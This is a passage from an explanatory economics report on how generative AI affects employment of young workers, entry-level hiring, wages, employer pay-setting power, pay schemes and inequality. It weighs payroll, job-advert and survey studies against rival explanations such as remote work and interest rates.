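Payroll data reveal a similar split by age. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and followed employment from November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would now stand at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%:

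1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened. The 19% gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young workers, not because 19% of them lost their jobs. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only 2% lower than in November 2022, because employers hired more of them for less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% across all ages.

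The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with its Claude models, which distinguish automation (AI doing a task in place of the worker) from augmentation (AI helping the worker do it). Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of automation in an occupation, and the link weakened with age. Augmentation showed no such link. Rising interest rates would not obviously explain why slower employment growth among young workers was linked to automation but not to augmentation.

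But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 percentage points in ADP's records and 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and disagree most for education, health and public administration. The evidence is therefore stronger for office jobs in business than for the whole economy.

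Exposure scores are also only a rough guide to who uses AI. Bick and colleagues found that the scores explain some of the variation in use across occupations, but far from all of it.

### Higher requirements for entry-level software jobs

Firms can keep a job but shut out beginners by asking for more experience. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, studied online job adverts for software developers in the US. In the year after ChatGPT's release, adverts asking for three years' experience or less fell by 14–15% relative to those asking for four or more. Junior adverts also fell relative to senior ones in other computing occupations, but those for software developers fell by a further 11–13%. There was no clear change for mechanical engineers, whose work overlaps less with what AI can do.

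Employers also raised the average experience required in software adverts from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, an increase of about four months. Almost all of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles, rather than from a shift towards more senior titles.

These two findings overlap. If an employer raises the experience required for a job from three years to four, the advert is counted as senior instead of junior, even though the job is the same. Some of the 14–15% fall may therefore reflect stricter requirements rather than fewer jobs, but either would leave new graduates with fewer openings.

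AI skills did not protect junior workers. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior job adverts listing AI or machine-learning skills fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or 46%. Senior adverts listing these skills fell by 9%. (Westby and colleagues report the junior fall as 86%, apparently because they divided by the later number.) The remaining junior adverts shifted towards general skills such as problem solving and attention to detail.

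The relative fall in junior adverts was about 20% at the largest fifth of firms and 13% at the rest. Westby and colleagues think large firms can reorganise their teams around AI more easily, though the Danish results point the other way.

### Could remote work be the cause?

Remote work spread in 2020 and 2021, mostly in the same office jobs that are exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. In their model, firms hire juniors partly for the work they do now and partly for the seniors they will become. Remote work makes juniors less worth hiring because supervising them takes more of seniors' time, and because juniors learn more slowly and so take longer to become seniors.

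Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They scored each occupation on AI exposure and on remote work, measured as the share of its adverts that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. The rankings of occupations on the two scores had a correlation of 0.77. The table shows how much the junior share of new hires fell after 2022, in percentage points, for each extra standard deviation of exposure.

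| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

An estimate for AI that ignores remote work absorbs part of remote work's effect, because the two go together:

AI estimate by itself = AI's effect + (correlation × remote work's effect)

The figures in the table imply a correlation of about 0.65 in this sample, and −0.41 + (0.65 × −1.42) gives −1.33, almost exactly the separate estimate. On this account, about 70% of the apparent effect of AI was due to remote work.

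Lambert and Schindler also matched firms with similar exposure to AI and remote work, then compared those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that had not. The junior share of hires and of job adverts later fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs.

However, their remote-work score is better than their AI score. It records what employers offered, while the AI score records which tasks a language model judged that AI could speed up. When two overlapping measures are tested together, the effect tends to be attributed to the one with fewer errors. Lambert and Schindler checked this with a simulation in which AI caused the whole effect but its score was half noise, and the effect was wrongly attributed to remote work in only 4.8% of runs. Random errors are therefore an unlikely explanation, but systematic ones remain possible,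 such as a score that is too high wherever workers could use AI but don't. The study had no measure of firms' actual AI use to test alongside the remote-work score.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work theory on their payroll data. When they adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the shortfall in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, shrank only from 18 percentage points to 15. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When the team followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two teams used different data and defined juniors differently, by age in the payroll study and by job rank in the other.

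The reply is weaker for the studies of AI adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested interest rates and the technology industry's hiring boom as other possible causes, but not remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. If so, part of the 9% fall in junior employment at AI adopters may come from remote work.

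### Interest rates and the hiring slowdown

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make future income worth less to a firm today, which discourages it from hiring people who need years of training. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that junior and senior job adverts in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). If AI were replacing juniors in particular, junior adverts should have fallen further than senior ones, and the fall should not have begun before ChatGPT came out.

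Cutting hiring by the same proportion at both levels can still reduce the number of juniors more, because juniors leave more often. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors and 100 seniors, and each year 30 juniors and 10 seniors leave. It normally replaces them all. If it halves its hiring at both levels, it will have 85 juniors and 95 seniors a year later, so the number of juniors will have fallen three times as much. This could account for part of the age gap in the payroll data. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would hurt them at that age.

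Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimated fall in the most exposed fifth, from 17.9 points to 17.8. But the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affect offices. A stronger point is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

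Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how AI adopters responded to unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021. After an increase, these firms did not cut junior jobs more than other firms did. But those surprises were small compared with the increases of 2022 and 2023, so the test can't rule out a stronger response to a much larger shock.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The payroll data also show a trend that AI can't explain. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers were better protected from the pandemic. Relative employment was back to roughly its starting level by November 2022, and has since fallen by about another 17 points.

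Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the whole decline were the end of a boom, it would have stopped at the old level instead of continuing for more than three years. This is a good argument, but the decline averaged about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the release did not visibly speed it up. Something else may have started the decline, and AI may have helped keep it going.

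The pandemic may also have left recent graduates less well prepared, and graduates tend to work in exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from 18 points to 9 and was significant only at the 10% level. If AI is best at the written knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and 18 is the better figure, but 9 is better if graduates have struggled for other reasons. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so poorer education can't be the whole explanation.

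Whether remote work or AI is the main cause affects what governments and firms should do. If it is remote work, Lambert and Schindler think firms can solve much of the problem by supervising and training remote juniors better. They cite an experiment in which one office day a month raised the productivity of people who otherwise worked from home. If it is AI, they think more drastic measures may be necessary, such as wage subsidies for junior workers.

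## Do wages rise when AI raises output?

Firms that hire fewer juniors might still pay more to the people they keep, because those people produce more with AI. Scheid (2026) reports that workers' share of US output fell from 55.3% to 54.1% in the year to June 2026, so total pay fell about 2% behind output. But this national figure doesn't show whether people who use AI were paid more, and inflation was also rising quickly that year.

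### Why pay can lag behind output

In a competitive labour market, employers pay the going rate, the wage similar workers could get elsewhere. Suppose call centres in a city pay $20 an hour, and one of them buys a tool that raises its agents' output by 15%. That centre doesn't need to pay its agents more, because their other job offers haven't changed. When its rivals buy the tool too, the centres will want to hire more agents and may bid up pay, but only if customers make more calls. If the number of calls stays the same, the centres need 13% fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87), and the going rate may fall.

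Pay depends on how much revenue one more worker would bring in (the value of marginal output), not on average output per hour. A programmer who writes twice as much code may bring in little extra revenue if a colleague still has to review it all before release.

Employers can also pay less than the value of marginal output if leaving is costly for workers. Economists call this labour-market power, or monopsony. Suppose a firm has 100 workers on $20 an hour and wants one more, and has to raise pay by 0.25%, or 5 cents, to get that person. The other 100 workers get the 5 cents too, which costs $5 an hour, so the new worker really costs $25. The firm will hire only if the worker adds at least $25, and will go on paying about $20. The general rule is:

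wage = value of marginal output × e ÷ (1 + e)

Here *e* is the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. In the example *e* is 4, so the wage is four-fifths of the value of marginal output. Researchers usually estimate *e* from the separation elasticity, the percentage change in departures for a 1% change in the wage. Higher pay also attracts recruits, and in a firm of stable size recruitment should respond to pay about as strongly as departures do. So *e* is roughly twice the size of the separation elasticity.

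Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, put the separation elasticity at 2.27 for American workers in white-collar service industries. That gives an *e* of 4.54 and a wage equal to 82% of the value of marginal output. If the separation elasticity fell to, say, 1.8, the wage would be 78%. A worker who adds $30 an hour would earn $24.58 in the first case and $23.48 in the second. If AI raised the worker's value by 5%, to $31.50, while the elasticity fell to 1.8, the wage would be $24.65, almost the same as the original $24.58.

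AI could weaken workers' bargaining position by giving employers an alternative to them. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told Quartz (2026) that a junior lawyer who could once demand 20% of the fees he or she billed now takes 10%, because the firm could use AI instead. That lawyer would have to bill twice as much to earn the same. Keum's figures were an illustration, not data, but there is evidence that earlier technology weakened workers' position in this way. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that between 1980 and 2016 American firms often automated the jobs of people who earned more than similar workers. According to MIT's *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, this inefficient choice of jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of automation's productivity gains.

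### Pay in the American jobs most exposed to AI

Azar and colleagues compared pay in jobs with different AI exposure before and after ChatGPT's release. They used a government survey of wages by occupation, with data to 2025, and records to June 2026 from Revelio, a company that compiles online résumés and job adverts. They compared occupations within the same industry and year in the government data, and within the same firm and year in Revelio's data. Both analyses adjust for remote work and cover only white-collar service industries such as finance, information and professional services.

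The table shows how far pay in a highly exposed job (more exposed than 90% of jobs) has fallen since 2022 relative to pay in a job with little exposure (more exposed than only 10%).

| | Median wage, everyone in the occupation | Starting pay in new jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.2% (not significant) | 3.9% |
| 2024 | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 2026, to June | no data yet | 10.8% |

These falls are relative, so pay in exposed jobs may still have risen, but by less than in less exposed jobs. Revelio estimates many starting salaries from the job's title, employer and location, which could introduce errors. But pay stated in job adverts, which doesn't depend on those estimates, fell by 8.7% by 2026.

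Starting pay in highly exposed jobs fell by 7.5% for juniors and 3.2% for mid-level staff by 2026. The estimated fall for senior staff was 1.8%, which could be due to chance. All three falls are smaller than the 10.8% for new jobs overall. One possible explanation is that exposed occupations shifted towards lower-paid ranks, though this would be surprising when firms that adopt AI have been hiring relatively fewer juniors. The gap may also arise because Azar and colleagues weighted the jobs differently in each analysis. For someone starting at a given rank, 7.5% or less is a better guide than 10.8%.

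Rank matters more than age in these results. Junior pay fell in all three age groups (22–30, 31–40 and 41–70), with the largest estimated fall among juniors over 40. Among mid-level staff, the fall was concentrated in people under 40, and among senior staff, no age group had a clear fall. Azar and colleagues suggest that older juniors may have fewer outside offers or find it harder to move to other work, but they couldn't test either explanation.

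The fall in the government survey is less certain than the table suggests, because its size depends on how the researchers weight jobs to make exposed and unexposed ones comparable. Averaged over 2023 to 2025, the fall is 4.6% with their preferred weights and about 1.3% without them. Both estimates are statistically significant.

Azar and colleagues found no significant change in employment in the same survey and conclude that firms adjusted pay before they adjusted the number of jobs. However, they estimate that employment fell by about 11%, with an uncertainty range from a 28% fall to a 10% rise, which is far too wide to show that employment held steady.

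### Has AI given employers more power over pay?

People in exposed jobs also became less likely to change employer. The share of workers who left in a given year fell by 3.0 percentage points more in highly exposed jobs than in little-exposed ones, a difference equal to almost a fifth of the earlier rate. Nearly all of the fall came from fewer people moving straight to another job. The share who left and stayed out of work did not change significantly. Departures fell at every rank and in every age group, including among senior staff, whose pay held up.

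This could affect pay, because changing employer is one of the main ways to get a raise, and the threat of leaving gives an employer a reason to offer one. Azar and colleagues found that departures also became less sensitive to pay after 2022. They used the formula above to estimate how far pay would then fall below the value of marginal output. The first two columns below show this gap, called the markdown, as a percentage of the wage. The last column shows how much pay would fall if the worker's output were worth the same as before.

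| Workers, by AI exposure | Markdown up to 2022 | Markdown from 2023 | Implied fall in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 27% | 37% | 7% |
| Second | 25% | 38% | 9% |
| Third | 22% | 35% | 10% |
| Fourth | 19% | 31% | 9% |
| Most exposed fifth | 10% | 17% | 6% |

The markdown grew by 75% in the most exposed fifth and by 38% in the least exposed, and Azar and colleagues read this as a sign that employers gained the most power where AI exposure was highest. But the most exposed workers started with such a small markdown that even a 75% increase costs them only about 6% of their pay, a smaller loss than in any other group. Taken literally, the estimates imply that their pay should have risen slightly relative to that of the least exposed workers. Their relative pay fell, so growing employer power can't be the main reason. A more likely reason is that firms value their work less.

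The markdown also grew at every level of exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI contributed. American employers were unusually short of staff in 2021 and 2022, and workers had less choice of jobs once the shortage ended. Azar and colleagues call their markdowns illustrative because the formula leaves out bargaining, perks and company pay scales. They also accept that AI may not have increased employers' power directly. If firms want less of the work that AI can do, workers get fewer outside offers and become less likely to quit over pay.

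### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard compared the pay of chatbot users with that of non-users in the same occupation. They covered 11 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and teachers, using monthly pay records up to December 2024. Chatbot users earned about 4% more than similar non-users, or 9% more where the employer encouraged chatbot use, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT was released. They found no change in either gap afterwards, and can rule out an average effect on pay above 2%.

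Saving one hour in eight would let someone do 14% more work (8 ÷ 7 = 1.14), yet in earnings records, even the people who reported the largest benefits, saving over an hour a day, saw no rise in earnings relative to non-users. This matches users' own reports, in which 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

The result is less striking for the average user. Korean users of generative AI said that it cut their working time by 3.8%. If Danes saved as much and spent all of that time on extra work, their output would rise by about 4%. The study can't rule out an effect on pay of up to 2%, so workers could have received up to half of that gain. It is good evidence that AI hasn't brought workers a large raise, but it can't show that employers kept the whole gain.

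Humlum and Vestergaard offer several explanations. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, or may accept the same pay for easier or more interesting work. Much of the time saved may also go into new tasks that add little revenue at first, such as checking AI's output and writing rules for its use. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers had no AI policy, encouragement or training, compared with around 17% where employers took active steps.

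The earnings of Danish chatbot users who changed occupation did grow faster than those of other Danish workers, by 12 percentage points, and about 3 of those points came from moving into better-paid occupations. But the comparison is with all workers rather than with people who changed occupation without using AI, so the move would probably have produced some of the 12 points even without AI.

### Why do the studies disagree?

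The two studies compare different people, which could explain much of the difference in their results. If AI makes a skill less scarce, pay may fall for everyone who sells that skill, whether or not they use AI. Comparing users with non-users in the same occupation would miss this fall, but comparing exposed with unexposed occupations would detect it. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such a fall and found that their 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings had stayed at about 20%. But a 5% drop in relative pay would lower that share only to 19.2%, a change that is easy to overlook.

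Another possible reason is that employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so a fall would appear first among new hires. If a fifth of the people in an occupation are new hires and they start on 10% less, average pay falls by only 2%. The dates matter too, because the Danish records end in 2024, before the largest falls in American starting pay. Neither reason is enough by itself, because American median pay had already fallen by 6.7% in 2024.

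National differences are harder to assess. Danish firms can hire and fire almost as easily as American ones, and most workers in the study negotiate their pay every year, so rigid labor rules don't obviously explain why pay didn't change.

None of these differences can explain why another American study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found little difference in base pay by age or AI exposure. It used the payroll records that showed falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs, and its data end in June 2026, like Revelio's. Among new hires, young people's starting pay had no obvious link to exposure, and older people's rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. Pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs only among people who stayed with the same employer, and the differences were small.

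The payroll records contain actual salaries but leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares. These matter most in well-paid, highly exposed jobs, so the records would miss a cut in them. The payroll study also covers all industries and doesn't compare pay within the same firm, whereas Azar and colleagues did. Firm size probably doesn't explain the conflict, because large firms make up a bigger share of the payroll sample than of the economy, and Azar and colleagues found the biggest pay falls at large firms. The conflict remains unresolved, which weakens the case for a fall in starting pay.

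Some studies have found that pay went up. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used a US household survey to compare the half of occupations more exposed to AI with the less exposed half. By August 2025, exposure had raised weekly earnings by an average of $89 in 2010 prices, with almost no change in unemployment. However, in April 2024 the survey replaced its fixed cap on recorded earnings, $2,884 a week, with the average for the top 3% of earners. People in exposed occupations earn more, and their recorded pay rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025, so the new rule may have produced part of the gain.

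Johnston and Makridis (*AI, Output, and Employment*) compared industries and states using records from nearly all US employers and estimated that each extra standard deviation of exposure to AI raised output by 7%. Chen and colleagues report that pay rose too, especially for young and highly educated workers. But the gains began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Johnston and Makridis attribute them to earlier AI tools for businesses, though industries that employ many office workers also did well in 2021 for other reasons.

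By contrast, the asset manager Apollo estimated that wage growth in jobs highly exposed to AI had declined by 6.7% since 2023, with a larger decline among the lowest earners, according to HR Dive. If that means 6.7% of the previous rate, growth of 4% a year would become about 3.7%, a drop workers would hardly notice.

### Does AI change which knowledge employers pay for?

Average pay can stay the same while the pay for particular kinds of knowledge changes. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, used the same US household survey to June 2026 to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter. They checked that the change in how high earnings are recorded did not drive their results.

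Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in occupations exposed to AI. That premium has since fallen by about 0.55 percentage points relative to other occupations, or roughly 2% of pay for a four-year degree. Levy Yeyati and colleagues attribute this to AI supplying much of the knowledge that people can write down and teach, which makes having learned it at university less valuable. Practical judgement is harder to copy, and becomes more valuable when written knowledge is easy to get.

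Their results for experience partly fit this explanation. An additional year of experience became worth 0.26 points more at three years of experience and 0.12 points less at 25 years, with the change reaching zero at about 18 years. Added together, these yearly changes mean that someone with 18 years of experience gained about 2.8% relative to a new entrant, and someone with 30 years gained about 1.6%. Late-career workers have therefore lost ground to people in mid-career but not to beginners. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think that part of what veterans know is tied to older ways of working and has lost value.

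These are changes in relative pay, so a steeper rise early in a career could mean that third-year workers earn more or that beginners earn less. Azar and colleagues found a fall in junior starting pay, which suggests that beginners earn less. The survey also doesn't record work experience, so researchers infer it from age and schooling, and they count a parent's ten years at home as experience.

### How pay schemes divide a gain

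Who gains within a firm depends on the pay scheme as well as the market. Suppose a weaker support agent resolves 2 cases an hour and a stronger one resolves 3, and each case is worth $10 to the company. An AI tool raises the weaker agent's output to 2.6 cases an hour and leaves the stronger agent's unchanged, much as in the customer-support study. The table shows hourly pay under four schemes.

| Pay scheme | Weaker agent, before → after | Stronger agent, before → after |
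|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of $15 | $15.00 → $15.00 | $15.00 → $15.00 |
| $6 a case | $12.00 → $15.60 | $18.00 → $18.00 |
| $6 a case, cut to $5.36 so that total pay stays the same | $12.00 → $13.93 | $18.00 → $16.07 |
| $15, plus an equal split of half the extra value | $15.00 → $16.50 | $15.00 → $16.50 |

Under the fixed wage, the employer keeps all $6 of extra value an hour. Under the piece rate, the weaker agent gets $3.60 of it. If the employer then cuts the rate, the stronger agent earns $1.93 less an hour for the same work. Raising bonus targets, as firms commonly do, has a similar effect.

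Workers who expect such a cut have a reason to hide what AI does for them. Someone who finishes a day's work by three o'clock may look busy until five rather than show the manager that the job takes six hours. This could be one reason Korean workers' time savings had almost no link to their output. Firms that want to see the gain can promise not to cut rates for a period, or share the gain by a formula like the one in the last row. But a shared bonus gives each person only a small part of the reward for their extra effort, especially in a big team.

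### Should top performers earn something for training the tool?

The stronger agent in this example may also have written some of the chats that shaped the tool's suggestions. The software company gave its top performers no extra pay for using their chats this way.

The company paid the agents for those chats at the time, usually with larger bonuses for top agents, and it owns the records. But the bonuses rewarded agents for the customers they served, not for the thousands of customers their colleagues later helped with the same methods. Neither side could have priced that use when the agents took the job, because it didn't yet exist. The agents may also lose future income, since their skill becomes less scarce once newcomers can imitate it.

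Individual agents have little power to demand payment for their chats. Suppose 200 top agents' chats let a tool create $1 million a year of extra value. An equal share would be $5,000 each. But if one agent withdrew, the tool would still have the other 199 agents' chats and work almost as well, so the company would have no reason to pay that person more than a few dollars. If all 200 withdrew together, the company could lose the full $1 million, so they could bargain for a significant part of it only as a group.

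Paying top agents could also benefit the company. Those who start relying on the tool's suggestions stop producing the better answers that later versions need. A bonus for new solutions that the developer adds to the tool would give them a reason to keep solving problems themselves, and would be easier to calculate than payment based on all past chats.

### What can unions bargain over?

Collective bargaining doesn't guarantee workers a raise when they use AI. Danish teachers have collective agreements with centrally set pay, while Danish software developers and marketing staff can negotiate more freely. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings in any of these occupations. The estimates for single occupations are imprecise, but neither system had produced an obvious gain by the end of 2024. Unions can't bargain for a share of extra revenue from AI if firms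 haven't earned any yet.

Unions may do better where AI uses a worker's own voice, likeness or recorded work, because consent then has a clear value. In July 2025, American video-game performers in the union SAG-AFTRA ratified a contract that ended an almost year-long strike. It requires companies to get performers' consent before using digital replicas of them, and to disclose how they use the replicas. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies cannot use the replicas to keep working without them.

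A support agent's chats are harder to protect this way because a model blends many people's work and customers can't recognise any individual agent. A rule against cutting piece rates or raising targets for a year or two after a new tool arrives might help agents more than payment for data. It would require only a record of the old rates, not an estimate of what each person contributed.

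## Do smaller performance gaps mean less inequality?

A pay scheme or a union contract divides the gain inside one firm. Inequality in a whole country also depends on how people in different occupations fare and on who owns the firms. Many people have still read the experiments as evidence that AI will make society more equal, a view that Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, calls the "great equalizer" narrative. The argument goes like this:

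1. When people do the same task, AI makes their output more alike.
2. Pay follows output.
3. Therefore AI will make pay more equal.

AI narrows gaps in output between workers on many tasks but not all, and in Benzell and Myers's model a gap that has narrowed can reopen as the tool improves. Even where the gap does narrow, it is only the gap between people who do the same job. Inequality also includes the gaps between junior and senior ranks, between occupations, and between people who live on wages and people who own capital, such as shares, buildings and machines. AI can narrow one of these gaps while widening another.

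### People do different tasks

Experiments compare people doing the same task, but in the wider economy people do different tasks, and AI helps with some far more than others. Suppose a firm pays two analysts $60,000 and $80,000 and a cleaner $30,000, and that pay rises in proportion to output. An AI tool raises the weaker analyst's output by 25% and the stronger one's by 5%, but doesn't change the cleaner's. The analysts now earn $75,000 and $84,000, so the gap between them falls from $20,000 to $9,000. But the gap between the average analyst and the cleaner grows from $40,000 to $49,500.

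US estimates suggest a similar pattern. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, estimated how much time AI could save in 923 occupations. The savings rose almost steadily with the expertise an occupation requires, and better-paid occupations usually require more expertise.

People of different ranks within a firm also do different work. Lichtinger gives the example of a law firm where a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients and plans strategy. In a trial, AI might help the associate most with the memo, but in the firm the partner could give the memo to AI instead. Trials can't record such decisions. Junior employment fell at American firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not.

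Job losses can even make pay look more equal. Suppose a firm pays two juniors $40,000 each and two seniors $100,000 each. It dismisses one junior and raises the other's pay to $50,000, because that person can now do the work of both. Seniors now earn twice as much as the remaining junior, down from 2.5 times. Pay statistics cover only people with jobs, so they would show a fall in inequality even though one of the four people no longer has a wage.

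The assumption that pay follows output is even weaker. Danish chatbot users had no detectable rise in earnings, and American studies of pay in jobs exposed to AI have conflicting results. Pay also depends on how many other people could produce the same output.

### What happens when an occupation loses its entry barrier?

Expertise benefits people by letting them produce more and by keeping out competitors who lack it. *Expertise* (2025), a theory paper by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, focuses on the second benefit. In their model, people must be able to do every task in an occupation, so only those who can do the hardest task can enter. Expertise beyond that level doesn't raise a worker's output in the job, but it gives them more jobs to choose from.

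The effect of automation therefore depends on which tasks it removes. Hosseini and Lichtinger use a looser rule than Autor and Thompson. In its simplest version, an occupation's requirement is the average of its tasks' requirements. Suppose a job has three equally important tasks that take 3, 6 and 36 months to learn, an average of 15. If AI takes over the hardest task, the average drops to 4.5 months and many more people can do the job. If it takes over the easiest, the average rises to 21 months and fewer people qualify. Autor and Thompson used this reasoning to explain why pay often rose in occupations full of routine work after machines took over routine tasks, even though employment fell.

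AI can also lower a barrier without taking over any task, by helping less qualified people do the hard ones. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's example, nurse practitioners could use AI to carry out parts of a diagnosis that used to require a doctor.

The theory has some support from job adverts. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey that covers 39 countries. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where automation lowered it.

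Consider an occupation that loses its barrier. Suppose 1,000 lawyers earn $50 an hour drafting wills. An AI tool makes each of them 25% faster, and also lets paralegals, who earn $25 an hour, draft wills just as well. Five hundred paralegals move into the work. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, the new wage is:

new wage ÷ old wage = (1 + g)^(1 − 1/σ) × (1 + n)^(−1/σ)

Here *g* is the productivity gain (0.25) and *n* is the growth in the number of people doing the work (0.5). The elasticity σ measures how strongly customers respond to price. If wills become 1% cheaper relative to other services, people buy σ% more of them.

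| | Wage if AI only makes lawyers faster | Wage if AI only lets paralegals in | Wage with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | $50.00 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| σ = 2 | $55.90 | $40.82 | $45.64 |
| σ = 5 | $59.77 | $46.11 | $55.12 |

When σ is 1, customers spend the same total on wills whatever the price, so faster drafting only makes wills cheaper, and 1,500 people share the money that 1,000 used to share. When σ is 5, cheaper wills attract so many extra customers that the lawyers earn more than before despite the competition.

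The paralegals who move gain in every case, since even $33.33 is more than $25. Those who stay behind may gain too, because 500 of their competitors have left. The example fixes the number of newcomers, though fewer would come if the wage fell to $33 than if it rose to $55. It also assumes that the law lets paralegals do the work. Where only licensed lawyers may do it, paralegals can't move into it even after AI has made the knowledge easy to get.

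### Do easier entry or higher productivity have the larger effect?

Hosseini and Lichtinger applied this model to the whole American labour market. They had a language model rate the expertise that 19,265 work tasks require, with and without an AI assistant. They used the ratings to estimate how many more people could enter each occupation, then combined this with their estimates of time savings. The table shows their results converted to the ratio of pay in an occupation near the top (higher than in 90% of jobs) to pay in one near the bottom (higher than in only 10%).

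| | Pay near the top as a multiple of pay near the bottom |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.17 |
| AI only lowers entry requirements | 2.90 |
| AI only raises productivity | 3.88 |
| Both | 3.46 |

Easier entry narrows the pay gap by about 9%, but higher productivity widens it by more, so the overall gap grows by 9%. Easier entry raises pay in low-wage occupations, because some of their workers leave for better jobs, and lowers it in the middle-wage occupations they move into. It hardly changes pay at the very top, because few people are close to qualifying for occupations such as surgery, even with AI's help.

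Easier entry into an occupation also takes time to affect pay gaps. In a second version of the model, people have to retrain to change occupation, and AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. Only about 80% of the effect appears within nine years.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, people have five kinds of skill, build them by doing demanding tasks, and consider future learning when they choose occupations. AI can speed up a task, take it over, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average pay rises by 28% and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24%. The ratio falls by 13% with slow progress and by 33% with rapid progress.

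Simplification accounts for the whole fall in inequality. Without it, inequality would rise slightly. Simplification helps less skilled people catch up within an occupation and enter occupations that used to be closed to them. But people learn less from easier tasks, so average skills decline.

The two models' results differ partly because only Althoff and Reichardt include gaps between people in the same occupation, where the experiments show that AI often helps weaker workers most. But the value of σ may matter more. Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5, while Althoff and Reichardt cite estimates close to 1. In the wills example, the lawyers' wage rises by 10% at the higher value and falls by a third at the lower one. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled labour replace each other usually fall between 1.4 and 2. Workers in different narrow occupations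 may replace each other more easily than these broad groups do, so 5 could be reasonable, but Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that inequality rises depends heavily on it.

Althoff and Reichardt's result depends on who uses AI. When they added the cost of adopting it, which they estimated from 2024 survey data to be higher for less educated workers, the pay ratio fell by 15% instead of 24%, and the average pay rise shrank from 28% to 0.3%. People have taken up AI quickly since 2024, so these estimates probably overstate today's costs, but in this calculation the large gains depend on nearly everyone learning to use AI at low cost.

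They also compare the model with what happened to radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would replace them within five years. By 2024 the number of American radiologists had grown by 23%, compared with 10% for all jobs. Their pay had risen by 30%, compared with 37% for all jobs. The model predicts this faster hiring and slower pay growth when AI makes a job easier to do. However, radiologists still need the same medical degree and years of training, so AI seems unlikely to have let many more people in. Growing demand for scans could explain the hiring just as well.

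### Who loses when AI takes over part of a job?

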